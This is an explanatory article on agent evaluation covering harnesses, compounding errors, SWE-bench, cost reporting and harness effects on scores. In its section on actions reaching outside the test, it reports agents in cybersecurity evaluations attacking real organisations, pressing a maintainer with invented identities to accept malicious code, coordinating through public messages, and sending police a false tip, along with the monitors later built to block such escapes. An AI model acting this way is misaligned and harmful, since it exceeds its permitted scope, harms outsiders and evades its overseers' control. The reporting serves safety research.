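# How evaluating AI agents differs from evaluating the models inside them

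## Models, harnesses and agents: how each is tested

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act. The model is the trained part, which takes in text and returns text. On its own, it retains nothing between calls and can request a tool but not run it, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, manages its history and determines when to stop. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a website or a simulated customer. The coding products Claude Code and Codex are harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, built around their own models.

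Most writers treat "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives one as an alternative for the other. Hugging Face also records a finer usage, in which the scaffold is what the model works from (its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the rules for reading its output) and the harness is the loop that calls the model. People who train models need that distinction more often than people who test them. An "evaluation harness" is a different program that hands out the tasks of a test, records what happens and adds up the results.

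### Testing a model by itself

The simplest test of a language model is a list of questions with an answer key. The tester sends each question to the model once, compares the reply with the key, and reports the share of correct replies. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects, is a familiar example. In one common way of running it, the tester reads the probability the model assigns to each answer letter and counts the most likely letter as its choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) associate fixed datasets and aggregate scores with a time when a model was a static component that turned one input into one output.

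Question 40 in such a test has the same wording whatever the model replied to question 39. Every model faces the same inputs, so the average is easy to interpret. Software can still distort the score, and El Filali and Bedar list several ways this happens: the tester wraps the question in the wrong prompt format, or changes the sampling temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the output), or a server silently cuts off the end of a long question. But a tester can settle all of these once, before the first question, and write them down.

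### One trial of an agent

Agents are tested on tasks instead of questions. One real task is based on a bug report for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code read a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) prints the report as an example of a well-specified task. The hypothetical attempt below follows the order of events that Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, but the commands are only illustrative.

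1. The testing software sets up a fresh copy of the repository as it stood before the human fix. Files left over from an earlier attempt could help or hinder the agent, so each attempt needs a clean start.
2. The harness builds the first input. It joins its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the text of the bug report.
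3. The model returns a tool call: search the repository for `kernS`.
4. The harness executes the search and gets back a file name and some line numbers.
5. The harness appends the call and its result to the earlier input and sends the whole text to the model again.
6. The model asks to open the file, then to run the crashing example, then to edit the function, then to run the example once more. The harness executes each call and appends each result. The edit changes the environment.
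7. The model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it, perhaps a sentence saying that the bug is gone. The harness takes this as the end and stops the loop.

Grading starts after the agent's closing message, which the grader ignores. The grader runs two groups of tests on the edited repository, neither of which the agent has seen. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. Here it includes a check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals 2*x/(x-1). The second group passed both before and after the fix, and is there to catch edits that repair one function but break another. The attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between what a booking agent says and the result. The agent's last message may say that a flight is reserved, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

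A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. The grader decides whether the trial succeeded, and can be a program, as here, another model or a person. A run is one pass of an agent through a whole task set, although many papers use "run" for a single trial. A rerun is a second run with nothing changed. Because a model samples its output, the agent may fail a task it passed the first time, and a rerun shows how much the score varies by chance. A baseline is an earlier score used for comparison with a new one.

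The history in step 5 has to fit in the model's context window, which limits how much text the model can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. When the text passes a threshold, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far, and the model continues from that list.

### The loop in notation

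Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write an agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M. A simplified form of their notation needs three lines for step t:

- yₜ ~ M(cₜ): the model samples an output y from the context c that the harness has built.
- eₜ₊₁ ~ T(eₜ, aₜ): the harness executes an action a in response to that output, and the environment moves from state e to a new state.
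- cₜ₊₁ = H(cₜ, yₜ, oₜ₊₁): the harness builds the next context from the old one, the output, and what it observed (o) after the action.

The output y and the action a are separate because the harness may reject a request or fail to parse it, and then nothing happens in the environment. The environment and the success criterion are outside the harness.

In a question list, the tester fixes every input c in advance. In an agent trial, the tester fixes only the first one, which also contains text from the harness. Suppose one model begins the SymPy task by searching for the function's name and another begins by running the whole test suite. Their inputs differ from the second step, and by the twentieth may have little in common beyond the bug report. Two trials of one model can diverge in the same way. An average over agent trials therefore summarises many different paths through a task, whereas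 an average over questions summarises replies to identical inputs.

### How errors accumulate

The loop also lets a mistake at one step spoil later steps. The standard illustration assumes that a task takes N steps, that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and that a single failed step ruins the task. The chance of success is then pᴺ. If p is 99%, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps and is about 37% at 100. To finish 100 steps nine times in ten, the agent would need a p of about 99.9%.

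A hundred steps is an ordinary length for an agent's trial. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven current models on 100 software tasks and found that the median trial took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. If every step had to succeed, and each had an independent 99% chance of doing so, trials of those two lengths would succeed 72% and 19% of the time. Yet Pigott found little relation between step count and score. The models surely differ in accuracy per step, so this isn't a clean test of that calculation, but it suggests that an extra step is often a check or a second try rather than just another chance to fail.

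In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to results from the research organisation METR on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human needs. He showed that a constant risk of failure per human-minute fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord inferred that tasks consist of many parts, all of which must go right, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He has since changed his view, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds.

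Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that neither conclusion follows from a curve of success against task length. If every task carries a constant risk but some tasks are riskier per minute than others, average success falls more slowly with length than it would under a single constant risk, as if the risk declined within each task. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring steps within a task, so Zhao gave two open models a synthetic task with checkable steps, then asked for twice as many steps and scored only the initial steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version in all four experiments, and the longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. So even for a given model and step, p depends on the rest of the task.

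Steps also depend on one another. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a repository was. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that no reply had come. One early mistake had decided all of those turns, so they were not 81 separate chances to go wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a wrong assumption or a faulty intermediate file stays in the agent's working state and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. Errors in the history can also make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and reports that models kept going for longer when given only the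 most recent turns, which hid most of their past errors. That remedy suits only tasks in which later steps do not need the older history.

If one error is enough to ruin a task, persisting in that error cannot explain why an agent does worse on long tasks than its short-task success rate predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task amounts to about four short ones, raising that rate to the fourth power predicts 33%, but the model solved 22.2%. The paper takes such gaps as a sign that agents persist in their errors. To fall below the prediction, though, an agent must fail more often even in trials that have gone well so far, as Zhao's models did, or the long tasks must have harder parts. Averaged over all ten models in the paper, the success rate was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, above the roughly 34% that the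 same calculation predicts.

Agents can succeed more often than multiplying their per-step success rates would predict, and one reason is that they can repair their mistakes. In the SymPy example, a bad edit would produce an error message when the agent reran the code, and the agent could correct the edit in the next step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of failed trials and found that a newer model was much more able to adapt to its mistakes than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had not worked. Agents do not reliably repair their mistakes, however. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed trials of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the trials, the transcript contained evidence contradicting the mistake while there was still time to fix it, and in 88% of those cases the agents did not use that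 evidence. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often agents in general catch their errors.

The formula is best used as a reference point. Measuring an agent's success rate requires running the whole trial with a harness, because the rate can't be calculated by multiplying the model's accuracy on single steps. The choice of harness directly affects how well the agent recovers from errors, since the harness determines which error messages reach the model and how long they stay in its context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, even argues that success on them depends more on how well the loop notices and recovers from failure than on the quality of the model's individual steps.

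### From question lists to SWE-bench

For most of the field's history, researchers evaluated models on static test sets, such as images of handwritten digits in the 1990s and later language benchmarks like GLUE and then MMLU. As models learned to use tools, researchers turned to tasks that require acting in an environment. SWE-bench, released in 2023, became the best known of these for software.

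Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories for *SWE-bench*. Each pairs a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub with the change that resolved it and the tests that came with that change. In the first systems they tried, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its edit in one go, without running anything. These systems were not agents in the present sense. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems.

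Some of the tasks were unfair. For example, a hidden test might require the exact wording of a warning that the report never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the problems, and in August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that passed. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models, and the best reported score reached 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an audit of 138 hard tasks found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, and that every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from training. Epoch AI now labels the set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The set is still the common reference in research on agent testing, and the Holistic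 Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of agents hosted at Princeton, also has a *SWE-bench Verified* page.

SWE-bench fixes the tasks and the tests but leaves the harness open. According to SWE-bench, its public leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. In 2024, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, with an early search-based harness and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. A score listed under the model's name could therefore be read as describing the model alone, the model and harness together, or both under one particular set of test conditions.

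## The view that agents need evaluation infrastructure of a different kind

One group of researchers holds that tools made for question lists can't score agents properly. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that evaluating agents differs from evaluating language models "in fundamental ways". Agents take on harder and more realistic tasks, usually without a single correct answer. They can run commands on a computer, and one trial can cost far more than one call to a model. A larger team with the same lead authors, again including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, then built the software they thought the field lacked. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) grant that frameworks such as HELM have standardised model testing, but argue that agents still need infrastructure that records how an agent got its result,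 what the attempt cost and where it went wrong.

Anthropic's engineers make a similar argument from their experience testing agents for release. The abilities that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate, because agents change their environment as they work and their mistakes compound.

According to this view, the difficulty of evaluating agents comes from what a trial is, so running question lists more carefully would not remove it. The view draws on several differences between testing a model and testing an agent, some of which support it much better than others.

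### Actions change the environment

An agent's actions leave files, database entries and accounts behind. Unless the tester resets the environment between trials, each trial starts in the state the previous one left. Its result then depends partly on the previous trial, and the score for the whole task set can depend on the order of the tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues found a case of this in WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The copy of the discussion site Reddit limits how often a user may post. If the posting tasks come one after another, they are much more likely to fail, even though the agent is no worse at posting. Testers usually assume that tasks are independent, and they could not tell from the final score that these are not.

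The remedy is to start every trial clean, as in the SymPy example. The software behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard can run an agent on the researcher's computer, in a container (a sealed package of software that a machine can create and discard quickly) or on a rented virtual machine. It can also keep the agent separate from the benchmark's software, which often depends on old versions of other programs.

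A reset restores only the starting point of a test. Anthropic notes that testing agents that deal with customers often requires a second language model to play the customer. A tester can restore an airline's database exactly, but the simulated customer may still phrase the complaint differently each time.

### Many routes lead to a correct result

An answer key works when a question has one right answer. Two programmers may fix the same bug in different files, and two booking agents may find the same flight through different searches. A grader that compared an agent's steps with a reference solution would therefore mark good work as wrong. For this reason, agent tests often check the end state, as SWE-bench does with its hidden tests.

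Someone still has to write down which end states count as success, and agents can find solutions that nobody thought of. Anthropic gives an example from τ2-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. On a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the intended solution would have, but the trial failed by the test's criteria.

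This problem also arises when evaluating models. HumanEval, for example, is a set of 164 programming problems for testing models, and it accepts any code that passes its tests. With agents, much of the evidence is in the environment, so the grader needs access to the environment after the agent stops.

Reusing a model benchmark for agents can make scores hard to compare. Some coding agents run the example tests that come with a HumanEval problem and try again if their code fails, but three of the 164 problems had no example tests. Kapoor and colleagues found that the developers of two agents had dropped those problems, while the developers of a third had written new examples. They also found that a leaderboard listed agents and plain models together despite such differences. Three problems can change a score by at most about two percentage points, but that can be enough to change the order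 of a leaderboard.

### Accuracy has a price

The tester of a question list usually pays for one call per question. An agent's bill depends on how many steps it takes, and it grows faster than the number of steps, because the harness sends the history again each time. Suppose every step adds k tokens (the fragments of words by which providers charge) to the history. Over n steps, the model reads

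k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens.

With k at 1,000, a 20-step trial uses 210,000 input tokens and a 40-step trial uses 820,000. At the September 2025 prices the leaderboard used, this input would cost $3.15 and $12.30 with Claude Opus 4.1, or about 2 and 8 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Actual costs are lower when the provider discounts repeated text or the harness shortens the history.

Testers who ignore cost can draw the wrong conclusion about which design is better. Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate coding agents that had high published scores on HumanEval with three much simpler ones. One simple agent called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. The second did the same but raised the temperature slightly each time, and the third started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure. Over five runs each,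 the agent that raised the temperature was not significantly less accurate than the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than it did, and the third cost over 50 times more. A high score could therefore reflect a clever design or just more attempts, and a reader could not tell which from accuracy alone. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that elaborate designs might be worth their cost on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

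The same paper distinguishes two groups that use benchmark scores. Researchers comparing models need a stable measure, which dollar prices don't provide because they change. A company choosing an agent for its product needs to know how much it will spend. NovelQA, a benchmark that asks questions about whole novels, shows how a test made for researchers can mislead such a company. It asks all the questions about a novel at once, so the model processes the book only once. Real users tend to ask one question at a time, and the model then has to process the novel again for each. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving a model the whole novel with using a system that looks up only the relevant passages. The two were about equally accurate, but the lookup system cost less than a twentieth as much when questions came one at a time, and half as much under NovelQA's procedure.

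### Trials are long

Kapoor and colleagues claim that their software cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading trials over hundreds of virtual machines. For example, if a benchmark has 500 tasks, as SWE-bench Verified does, and each trial lasts half an hour, one machine running them in sequence needs more than ten days, while 200 machines need an hour and a half. Much of the engineering consisted of starting the machines, giving each task the processor or memory it needed, and shutting the machines down again.

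Running evaluations in parallel can distort measurements of how long agents take. Providers limit how many requests a customer can make, and an agent that has to wait looks slower than it would in normal use. The leaderboard paper gives this as a reason for not reporting agents' running times.

Long trials also need limits, and the choice of limit can favour some agents over others. The developers of SWE-agent, a harness for coding tasks, capped spending at $4 per task. At the leaderboard's prices, $4 buys about 267,000 tokens of input from Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.2 million from GPT-5, so the same cap would stop Claude Opus 4.1 long before GPT-5. A cap on steps treats the two models alike but penalises an agent that works in many small steps. Either cap is acceptable, but a score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the limit.

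Even with the cap, one run of SWE-agent over the full SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that this expense is why agent results rarely include error bars. When they repeated published evaluations five times, many reported scores were higher than their best run, and some reported baselines were lower than their worst.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The leaderboard is meant to provide most of this infrastructure in one place. Its software accepts any agent with a standard function that takes a task and returns a response, so testers can change the harness without rewriting the benchmark. It logs the token count and price of every model call. A single command runs the whole process, from the first trial to updating the leaderboard.

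Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 30 benchmarks and chose nine, covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They ran nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, for a total of 21,730 trials, which cost about $40,000, or less than two dollars each. Earlier work had left little to compare, because four or more of these models had been tested in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

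The evaluation covers many combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but not all of them. After the team discarded a harness whose prompt contained examples from the test, three benchmarks had two harnesses each and the other six had one. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire project. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are now useful mainly for what they show about method.

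The results support the case for reporting cost. An agent is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other agent, or mixture of agents, is more accurate for the same money or less. The most expensive model tested was on that frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, which consists of data analysis tasks, o4-mini matched GPT-5's score of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. But prices go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, which is a reason to publish token counts as well, so that later readers can calculate the cost at current prices.

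The leaderboard's most quoted surprising result is about reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model writes to itself before it acts. The team compared lower and higher settings for four models in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting did not improve accuracy. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is a stronger claim, because the 21 include ties. The 21 are also weak evidence of harm, because if effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, 21 or more of 36 would come out this way about one time in five. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens. The result does show that testers can't assume more reasoning helps, so the setting belongs in the record with the score.

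The team left cybersecurity benchmarks for later because they were hard to fit into the software. The most serious failures of isolation came to light in cybersecurity tests in 2026.

### Actions can reach outside the test

A container or virtual machine protects the tester's other computers and keeps trials from affecting one another. It gives much less protection to people and systems elsewhere if the agent has an internet connection.

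On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the data to an evaluation in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

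No agent broke out of its virtual machine. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as was common in such tests. General security monitoring raised the alarm afterwards, since nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope, but agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

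The incident was also a failure of measurement. Each run started on a fresh virtual machine, but the agents shared the public internet. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, and 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would behave this way.

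Anthropic had a similar problem, though it had not chosen to allow internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told that the test was a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts.

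It was hard to find out which tests had been online. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four cases. The fourth was in a group of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has also added a program that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment and unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks such an action before the harness executes it, ends the task and alerts a person.

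Milder cases came from ordinary tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies, with minimal impact. One model had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

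Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the company plans to keep it off until it can guarantee control of its agents. Open internet access is also no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

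AISI (2026) concludes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That seems right, because testers are still finding out how the model behaves and can't rely on its behavior to keep the test safe. But restricting the environment makes the test less realistic. An agent that will search the web in use faces a different task when the test gives it a frozen copy of the web or no access at all. AISI is now trying to build network controls precise enough to preserve some safety and some realism.

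### A difference of kind or of degree?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that agents have only made old problems bigger. A single model's score already depends on the prompt format, the temperature and the program that extracts the answer from the reply. A model that writes a full sentence ending in the correct letter can score zero if the program expects only the letter. Extra spending also raises plain model scores. Kapoor and colleagues themselves cite work showing that calling a model several times and taking a majority vote improved results on MMLU. They also cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which went from solving almost no problems to solving over 15% with 1,000 attempts at each and over 30% with a million.

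Many of the obstacles the leaderboard team met would also affect anyone testing models from several companies on a list of questions. Kapoor and colleagues report that providers count tokens differently and sometimes replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that resellers may serve a compressed version of the model. The proponents' 2025 paper also leaves the term "agent" undefined and treats being "agentic" as a matter of degree, with a system counting as more agentic when its environment is more complex and humans supervise it less. It would be odd for agents to need a different kind of test if they differ from models only in degree.

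The sceptic is right about many of the obstacles, but an agent test does have to be a running system. A tester can settle the prompt format and the extraction of answers in advance, but not the later inputs of an agent trial, which depend on the agent's own actions. A tester can save a list of questions and give it to next year's model, but can't reuse a saved transcript this way, because its tool results answer the old model's requests. As soon as the new model makes a different request, the tester needs a working environment to respond. The environment's feedback doesn't always make scores more sensitive to small changes, since an error message can also help an agent correct a mistake.

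A second requirement is that the tester reset everything the agents touched, because lasting changes to the environment can make results depend on the order of the tasks. The clearest difference from a list of questions is that an agent's mistake may harm people outside the test as well as lower its score. Running more trials, the usual way to make noisy scores more precise, also gives agents more chances to do damage.

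These features don't always come together, as four kinds of test show.

| Test | Later inputs depend on earlier actions | Actions leave lasting changes | Actions can affect outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions | No | No | No |
| Research in a frozen document collection | Yes | No | No |
| Bug fix in a sealed container | Yes | Yes | No |
| Errands on live websites | Yes | Yes | Yes |

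So tests do need different kinds of infrastructure, depending on their row in the table, but the word "agent" is only a rough guide to which kind. A chatbot with no tools still needs a running system if the test has it talk to a simulated customer, while an agent that only reads frozen documents can't damage anything outside the test.

The argument is much weaker for cost reports and parallel machines, which would also improve many question-and-answer benchmarks. Here agent evaluations differ in scale, although that can be reason enough to write new software, since a multiple-choice test doesn't need hundreds of virtual machines. Even perfect infrastructure would provide only a trustworthy score for one agent under stated conditions. It would not show how much of that score is due to the model and how much to the harness.

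## The view that a score belongs to the model and harness together

Leaderboards usually show one score beside a model's name. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks such scores can't rank models unless readers know which harness each model used. In their view, such a score measures only the agent as a whole, because the model and harness produce it together.

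Most people who test agents would probably agree so far. The paper also makes a bolder claim, which it calls the Binding Constraint Thesis (a binding constraint is the limit that actually holds a result back). The thesis is that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the choice of harness often changes the score at least as much as the choice of model.

### The harness as a controller

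The theoretical argument comes from control engineering, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves, as a thermostat does. Because everything a model learns about its own actions comes through the harness, Zhang and colleagues call the model "open-loop", meaning that it has no feedback of its own, and treat the harness as the controller that closes the loop. They define three quantities that the controller is supposed to govern:

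- Stability: on average, no step takes the agent further from a finished task. If V(sₜ) is the distance between the agent's state s at step t and the states that count as success, a run is stable when E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ) at every step.
- Context drift: how far the context has moved from where it started. The formula is δₜ = D_KL(pₜ ‖ p₀), where p is a numerical summary of what the context contains and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
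- Control lag: the number of steps between the moment the harness detects a fault, such as a failed tool call, and the moment a correction reaches the model. Until then the model keeps building on a faulty state.

According to the paper, none of these is a property of the model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines what happens after a mistake. This is the paper's explanation for how a small change to the harness could matter more than a new model.

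Only control lag really fits this description. The state at the next step depends on what the model does, so a model that chooses better actions makes a run more stable in the same harness. METR's finding that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4 also suggests that recovery depends partly on the model. Context drift has a different problem, which is that an agent that has read ten relevant files has a context very unlike its first one, though it may have lost nothing that matters. For practical use, the paper proposes simpler measures, such as the share of relevant files and tests still in the context, but Zhang and colleagues did not calculate them in their experiment.

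They also answer the objection that stronger models will soon manage their own context and recovery. They point out that as models improved, the developers of Claude Code redesigned parts of the harness rather than simply removing them. This shows that harnesses still matter, but not whether they matter as much as they did. The theory makes a large harness effect plausible, but measuring its size takes data.

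### Splitting the variance

In the paper, B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H. The harness variance, HV(M), measures how much model M's scores vary across harnesses, and the model variance, MV(H), measures how much scores in harness H vary across models. Both are average squared distances from the mean, so they are in squared points. In a crossed design, where every chosen model runs in every chosen harness, a tester can compare the average HV across models with the average MV across harnesses.

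The total variance of the scores in such a grid also splits exactly into three parts:

total = model part + harness part + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' mean scores, each averaged over all the harnesses. The harness part is the variance of the harnesses' mean scores, each averaged over all the models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises when a harness suits some models better than others. Suppose model A scores 60% in one harness and 40% in another, and model B does the reverse, so that which model is better depends entirely on the harness. Both models and both harnesses average 50%, so the model and harness parts are zero and all the variance is interaction.

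Zhang and colleagues confusingly use the labels HV and MV for both the averages and the separate parts. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, proves that average HV equals the harness part plus the interaction, and that average MV equals the model part plus the same interaction. The interaction therefore can't affect which average is larger, but a large one brings their ratio closer to 1.

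### Gaps on public leaderboards

The paper's first evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. It has 731 public tasks, and their solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard harness of Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the harness therefore moved the score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness, which scored from 41.0% to 45.9%.

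The higher figure is doubtful as a measure of what Claude Code adds. Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported, and others have measured lower scores. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports 49.75% for the same model in Claude Code on the same 731 tasks. That is 3.9 points above the standard harness, whose score has a margin of error of 3.6 points either way on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. Joobandi's employer sells a competing agent, so it had no reason to inflate Claude Code's score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 51.4% in a harness that gives the model only a command line. Because even this simple harness beat the standard one by 5.5 points, some of the original gap may come from time limits, network access or other test settings rather than from Claude Code's design.

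A simpler explanation for the 4.9-point spread among models is that it covers only the top six entries on a leaderboard, which tend to have similar scores. An earlier list on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page has seven models in that harness, all limited to 250 turns, and their scores range from 16.2% to 43.7%.

The gaps between harnesses are much larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The leaderboard tested models in SWE-agent, a specialised harness with its own commands for editing code in a repository, and in its own generalist harness, which keeps the same setup on every benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the generalist harness, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini scored 48 points lower with the generalist harness. Kapoor and colleagues found that models scored higher with SWE-agent in 11 of 12 such comparisons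 on this benchmark.

Chance can't explain gaps this large, even though most entries come from a single run and two runs of one agent with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 14 points apart. But the gaps show how much a general-purpose harness lowers scores on a specialised job, not how much two harnesses built for coding would differ. Zhang and colleagues also say the gaps are much larger than the spread among models in either harness, but the leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page contradicts this. With SWE-agent alone, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning effort scored 72%. This doesn't refute the thesis, because the thesis covers only models of similar ability and these two are not.

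Zhang and colleagues rely partly on a weak example to show that model and harness interact. Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents called WarpGrep, tested several models on SWE-bench Pro with and without it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tool revealed the interaction by reversing the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Morph reports that WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model tested, which is almost no interaction. Gains that similar can reverse the order of two models only if their scores were within a tenth of a point of each other, or if one model had the tool and the other didn't.

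CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, is a much better example because changing the harness reversed the order of two models by margins far too large to dismiss. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's own harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and almost ten points lower in Claude Code. The leaderboard's team did not know why. Anthropic might have tuned the newer model to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS similarly found that OpenAI's models scored between 4 and 25 points higher in Codex than in the command-line harness.

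The rest of the paper's list is mostly successful redesigns. Grok 4 went from 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent to between 72% and 75% in its developer's own harness. An unnamed model went from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, after changes to its prompt, checks and intermediate software. Developers seldom announce redesigns that achieved nothing, so such a list can't show what a typical harness change does. Some direct comparisons have found little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no significant advantage for either product over METR's default harnesses, and Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points.

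Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the public evidence is observational. Different teams with different budgets built these harnesses, which differ in many ways at once. The researchers therefore ran their own experiment.

### Three models in three harnesses

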